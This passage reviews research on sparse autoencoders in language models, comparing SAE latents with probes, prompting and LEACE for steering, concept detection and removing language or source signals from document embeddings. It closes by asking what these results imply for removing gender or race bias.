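Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relied more on labels in *Steering LLMs?*, a later rebuttal of AxBench. They matched latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. For each pair, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though prompting was still better.

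Jørgensen and Hansen also required a minimum output score, but this added little. Most of their gain came from matching each latent with the right concept, although keeping only the 50 best matches must also have helped. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

Even a well-matched latent is seldom the only one for its concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, which the paper links to the splitting of one concept into several latents. Any of these near-duplicates will do for steering, but removing the concept requires finding and deleting all of them.

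### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared detection more thoroughly. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

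Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, which used the original activations, were ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

With enough methods, one will win any given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method for each task by its performance on validation data, as someone who hadn't seen the test data would have to, and then recorded its test result. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. SAE probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them made the average test result slightly worse.

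That was with plenty of clean data, where SAEs had little to offer. The researchers expected the dictionary to help in harder conditions, because a probe restricted to meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidents of the training set. They tried four such conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% positive examples.
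- Wrong labels, for up to half of the training examples.
- Test texts of a different kind from the training texts, on eight tasks.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on texts of a different kind. For example, a latent for "living room" identified English texts containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

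Using only the last token could put SAEs at a disadvantage, since a latent may fire earlier in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. Adding a linear probe that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the SAE share to 8.7%, so the result depends heavily on how much effort goes into the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues report using 60 datasets for this test, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

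Two of the 113 tasks concern gender and none concerns race. In one, the probe has to tell from a historical figure's name whether the person is male. A single latent, described as firing on references to women, reached an AUROC of 0.892 on this task. That is much better than the 0.63 and 0.72 of Ahsan and Wallace's Black latents, although gender is easier to infer from names than race is from discharge summaries.

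### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think that the negative results have a common cause. In AxBench and the 113 datasets, the researcher names the concept in advance and the method has to detect it or steer towards it. SAEs have done well where the researcher didn't know the concept beforehand, such as when they helped find which features of a headline predict how many readers click on it. The paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, responds to growing pessimism about SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, had given them lower priority after seeing the results on probing and steering.

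Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are at a disadvantage when the concept is already known. A probe on latents can use only the information the SAE captured, which is less than the original activation contains. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But SAEs routinely produce lists of concepts that nobody thought of, which neither a prompt nor a probe can do.

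A probe with less information can still outperform one with more when examples are few, if its information is easier to use. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments with scarce data, this advantage rarely appeared.

Their paper also has two examples that weaken the case for SAEs as tools of discovery, because ordinary logistic regression led to the same discoveries. In the first, a latent helped them notice that many labels are wrong in CoLA, a standard set of sentences for testing grammar. For instance, "He will can go" is labeled grammatical. In the second, a latent revealed that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. To see what the logistic regression classifier for ChatGPT text had learned, the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and read the tokens with the highest scores, which were mostly punctuation.

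However, a probe gives only one direction, which may mix several causes that the latents separate. This could matter when auditing a hiring model, where race, gender, age and college prestige might all affect the same decision.

Peng and colleagues name fairness auditing as a use for SAEs, but by their distinction, removing gender or race is acting on a known concept. That would imply using latents to find a bias and another method to remove it. The distinction is hard to apply here, though, because the clinical terms through which race affects a diagnosis may be unknown even though race itself is a known concept.

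Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. They cite several recent positive results, including that of Arad and colleagues.

### Removing language or source from document embeddings

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these comparisons to bias removal. It concerns the embeddings that search engines use to find similar documents. Two texts about the same court case should have similar embeddings, but texts in the same language or from the same publisher also tend to have similar ones. The aim is to remove this unwanted effect of language and publisher without using language or source labels for any document.

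They compared three ways to do this, along with ordinary LEACE, which does get the labels:

- **PCA removal** deletes the $r$ directions along which the embeddings vary most, in the hope that the unwanted signal lies there. The simplest version deletes one.
- **k-means LEACE** sorts the embeddings into clusters and runs LEACE with the cluster numbers as labels. It chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are.
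- **SAE-LEACE** trains an SAE on the embeddings and picks the 32 latents whose firing is most informative about the clusters. It then computes each document's component along each of the 32 latent directions, and LEACE erases those 32 numbers.

Like Select-and-Project, SAE-LEACE uses latents only to choose directions for a linear edit, so it is not latent ablation.

The table shows two of the six collections, with embeddings from E5, a small multilingual model. One has 2,784 Swiss legal items, each in German, French and Italian. The other has documents about US Supreme Court cases from three sources. Readability is the AUROC of a newly trained linear probe that predicts the language or source, where 0.5 is chance. Retrieval is how often a matching document, such as a translation, is among the ten nearest documents.

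| Edit | Language readable | Retrieval, Swiss texts | Source readable | Retrieval, court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 49.2% | 0.999 | 62.6% |
| PCA, one direction | 0.906 | 89.7% | 0.882 | 72.1% |
| k-means LEACE | 0.577 | 96.9% | 0.699 | 78.7% |
| SAE-LEACE | 0.615 | 91.6% | 0.727 | 77.0% |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 96.9% | 0.615 | 80.0% |

On the Swiss texts, k-means LEACE did exactly as well as LEACE with the true labels, because the clusters were essentially the three languages. Deleting a second principal component lowered readability from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised retrieval to 96.8%. Three languages differ along at most two dimensions, and the first two principal components contained 99% of that difference. On this collection, deleting those two components, which requires neither labels nor an SAE, gave better retrieval than SAE-LEACE did with 32 directions,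 and almost the same readability.

SAE-LEACE did better than k-means LEACE where the clusters didn't match the unwanted signal. On court cases embedded with another model, MiniLM, k-means LEACE left source readability at 0.950, compared with 0.860 for SAE-LEACE and 0.611 for LEACE with true labels. The SAE may have found source information that the clusters missed, but SAE-LEACE also removed 32 dimensions, a much larger edit, which could explain the difference.

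### Edits of equal size

To separate the effect of the choice of directions from that of the size of the edit, Kiepura and colleagues deleted just enough principal components (18 to 23) to move the embeddings as far, on average, as SAE-LEACE did. They also tried random directions and different ways to use the same 32 latents. In the table, "linear" is the AUROC of a logistic regression trained to predict the language or source, and "nonlinear" is the AUROC of a small neural network trained to do the same.

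| Edit | Swiss: linear | Swiss: nonlinear | Swiss: retrieval | Court: linear | Court: nonlinear | Court: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-LEACE | 0.616 | 0.838 | 91.4% | 0.727 | 0.797 | 77.4% |
| PCA of equal size | 0.600 | 0.817 | 88.2% | 0.677 | 0.756 | 77.4% |
| LEACE on 32 random latents | 0.630 | 0.842 | 90.9% | 0.742 | 0.814 | 77.2% |
| LEACE on random directions, equal size | 0.781 | 0.893 | 91.1% | 0.861 | 0.894 | 76.7% |
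| Projecting out the 32 latent directions | 0.998 | 0.999 | 89.4% | 0.995 | 0.996 | 74.6% |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 96.9% | 0.615 | 0.880 | 80.0% |

Neither SAE-LEACE nor PCA of equal size is clearly the better method. PCA removed slightly more of the unwanted signal by both measures. It also reduced linear readability more in all six settings, although the difference on a collection of news articles was within the margin of error. SAE-LEACE preserved retrieval better on the Swiss texts and did better on two other collections, while PCA did better on court cases with MiniLM.

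Random latents from the same dictionary did almost as well as the chosen ones, and using the true labels to choose latents improved linear readability by at most 0.005. Random directions did much worse than latents, so the dictionary does help.

A neural network could still read the signal after each of these edits. LEACE with true labels removed nearly all of the signal that a linear probe could read, but left nonlinear readability at 0.923 on the Swiss texts. The larger edits removed more of the nonlinear signal, as 35 rounds of INLP did with gender in word vectors.

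Edits that remove many dimensions also lower search quality outside the original collection. When Kiepura and colleagues applied the fitted edits to five unrelated legal search tasks, SAE-LEACE lowered a standard measure of search quality by 0.007 to 0.020, and PCA of equal size lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017. Edits that removed only a few dimensions generally had little effect.

**Why deleting the latent directions failed.** Projecting out the same 32 latent directions $v_i$ left language almost perfectly readable, at 0.998, while SAE-LEACE reduced this to 0.616. Projection deletes each $v_i$ itself. To erase a document's component along $v_i$, LEACE has to delete the direction that covaries with that component, $\Sigma v_i$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ turns $v_i$ towards the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

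Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated with variances 100 and 1, $x_1$ represents language, and a latent has the direction $v=(0.3,1)$. Projecting out $v$ leaves a multiple of $x_1-0.3x_2$, which is almost pure language. SAE-LEACE instead deletes $\Sigma v=(30,1)$ and leaves a multiple of $x_1-30x_2$, in which language accounts for only 10% of the variance. SAE-LEACE therefore tends to delete the directions that vary most, much as PCA does, which probably explains why the two methods give such similar results.

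Kiepura and colleagues did not test ordinary latent ablation, but their results imply that ablating these 32 latents could not have hidden the language from a new linear probe if the edit kept the SAE's reconstruction error. Such an edit subtracts multiples of the latents' directions and changes nothing outside their span, where a new linear probe could read language with an AUROC of 0.998. Ablating more latents might hide the language, but it would still leave everything outside their span unchanged.

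Retrieval on the Swiss texts nevertheless rose from 49.2% to 89.4% after the projection. The language of a text could still be identified as well as before, but it no longer had much influence on which documents were close together.

### From adding a concept to removing one

AxBench provides little evidence about deleting latents, because its steering test adds an SAE latent's direction at every token, whether or not the latent fires. Ablating a latent is more selective because the size of the edit depends on how strongly the latent fires, and the test does not measure this selectivity. It compares two fixed vectors and finds that the difference in means is somewhat better than the latent's direction at making a model mention a concept.

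Arad and colleagues' output score doesn't transfer directly to deletion either, because it measures the effect of turning a latent up far beyond its normal strength. Deleting a latent only removes the effect it was already having, so deleting one that was off changes nothing. A high output score for a word like "she" therefore doesn't guarantee that deleting the latent will change a decision about a résumé. In Shan and Mueller's experiments, latents with a large effect on the answer were the better choice for race but a much worse choice for education.

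The methods also rank differently for adding a concept than for removing one. Prompting was by far the best way to make Gemma mention a concept. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, instructions to ignore race failed once the prompts became realistic, but a linear edit worked. A model can follow an instruction to write about baseball, and a judge can check the result, but a model told to ignore race may not detect that it is using race.

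Kantamneni and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that tested removal, with opposite results. In one, holding latents at a fixed value was less effective than the baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. In the other, deleting latents was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. SCR could in principle provide many more removal tests, but its scores are unreliable and no one has published them for linear erasure.

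### From detection to debiasing

One good signal is enough to detect a concept, but erasing the concept requires removing every usable signal. The latent for women's names detects them well, with an AUROC of 0.892. If it never fired on men's names, it would have to fire on 78% of women's names to reach that score. Deleting it would not change the activations for the other 22%, and a new probe might still find gender in what remains of the activations for the 78%.

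Bad results from SAE probes are a safer guide to latent ablation than good ones. Deleting the "living room" latent, for example, would remove little or nothing from French texts, because it doesn't fire on them. The weakness of SAE probes on unfamiliar texts therefore suggests that latent ablation may also work poorly there. Linear edits face a similar risk, since a direction fitted to one kind of text may not suit another, but ACE did carry over from short synthetic scenarios to résumés.

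Whether an attribute can still be detected is also an imperfect guide to bias. The Swiss texts became far easier to match across languages even though their language could still be detected. Similarly, one edit to CLIP-style image embeddings made search results more balanced, although a classifier could still identify gender. A method that performs best on detection tests may be removing information that had little effect on the output.

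### From language or source to gender or race

The label-free methods work when the unwanted signal dominates the embeddings. Language dominates in the Swiss collection, where it takes up the first two principal components. Gender is unlikely to dominate a set of biographies, because people in different professions do such different things. Clustering would probably separate the biographies by profession before gender, and k-means LEACE would then erase profession.

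Every item in the Swiss collection also exists in all three languages, so language is unrelated to content, and erasing it removes no information that a search engine needs. By contrast, gender and profession are correlated in *Bias in Bios*, and race is correlated with some illnesses. Kiepura and colleagues state that they did not examine how such correlations affect erasure. On the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, the clusters could at best separate two groups that differ in both gender and profession, so an edit fitted to them would have the same problem that LEACE has there.

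Court cases embedded with MiniLM are probably a better analogy for gender, because the leading principal components contained only 27% of the information about the source. On these cases, all the unlabelled methods performed much worse than LEACE with true labels. Labels for gender, and often for race, are easy to get, so there is rarely a reason to do without them.

The limit on latent ablation follows from the form of the edit, so it applies to gender and race as much as to language. After deleting a set of gender latents, a researcher can check for this limit by projecting out the latents' directions and training a new gender probe on what remains. If the probe still predicts gender, no change to those latents' strengths could have prevented it.
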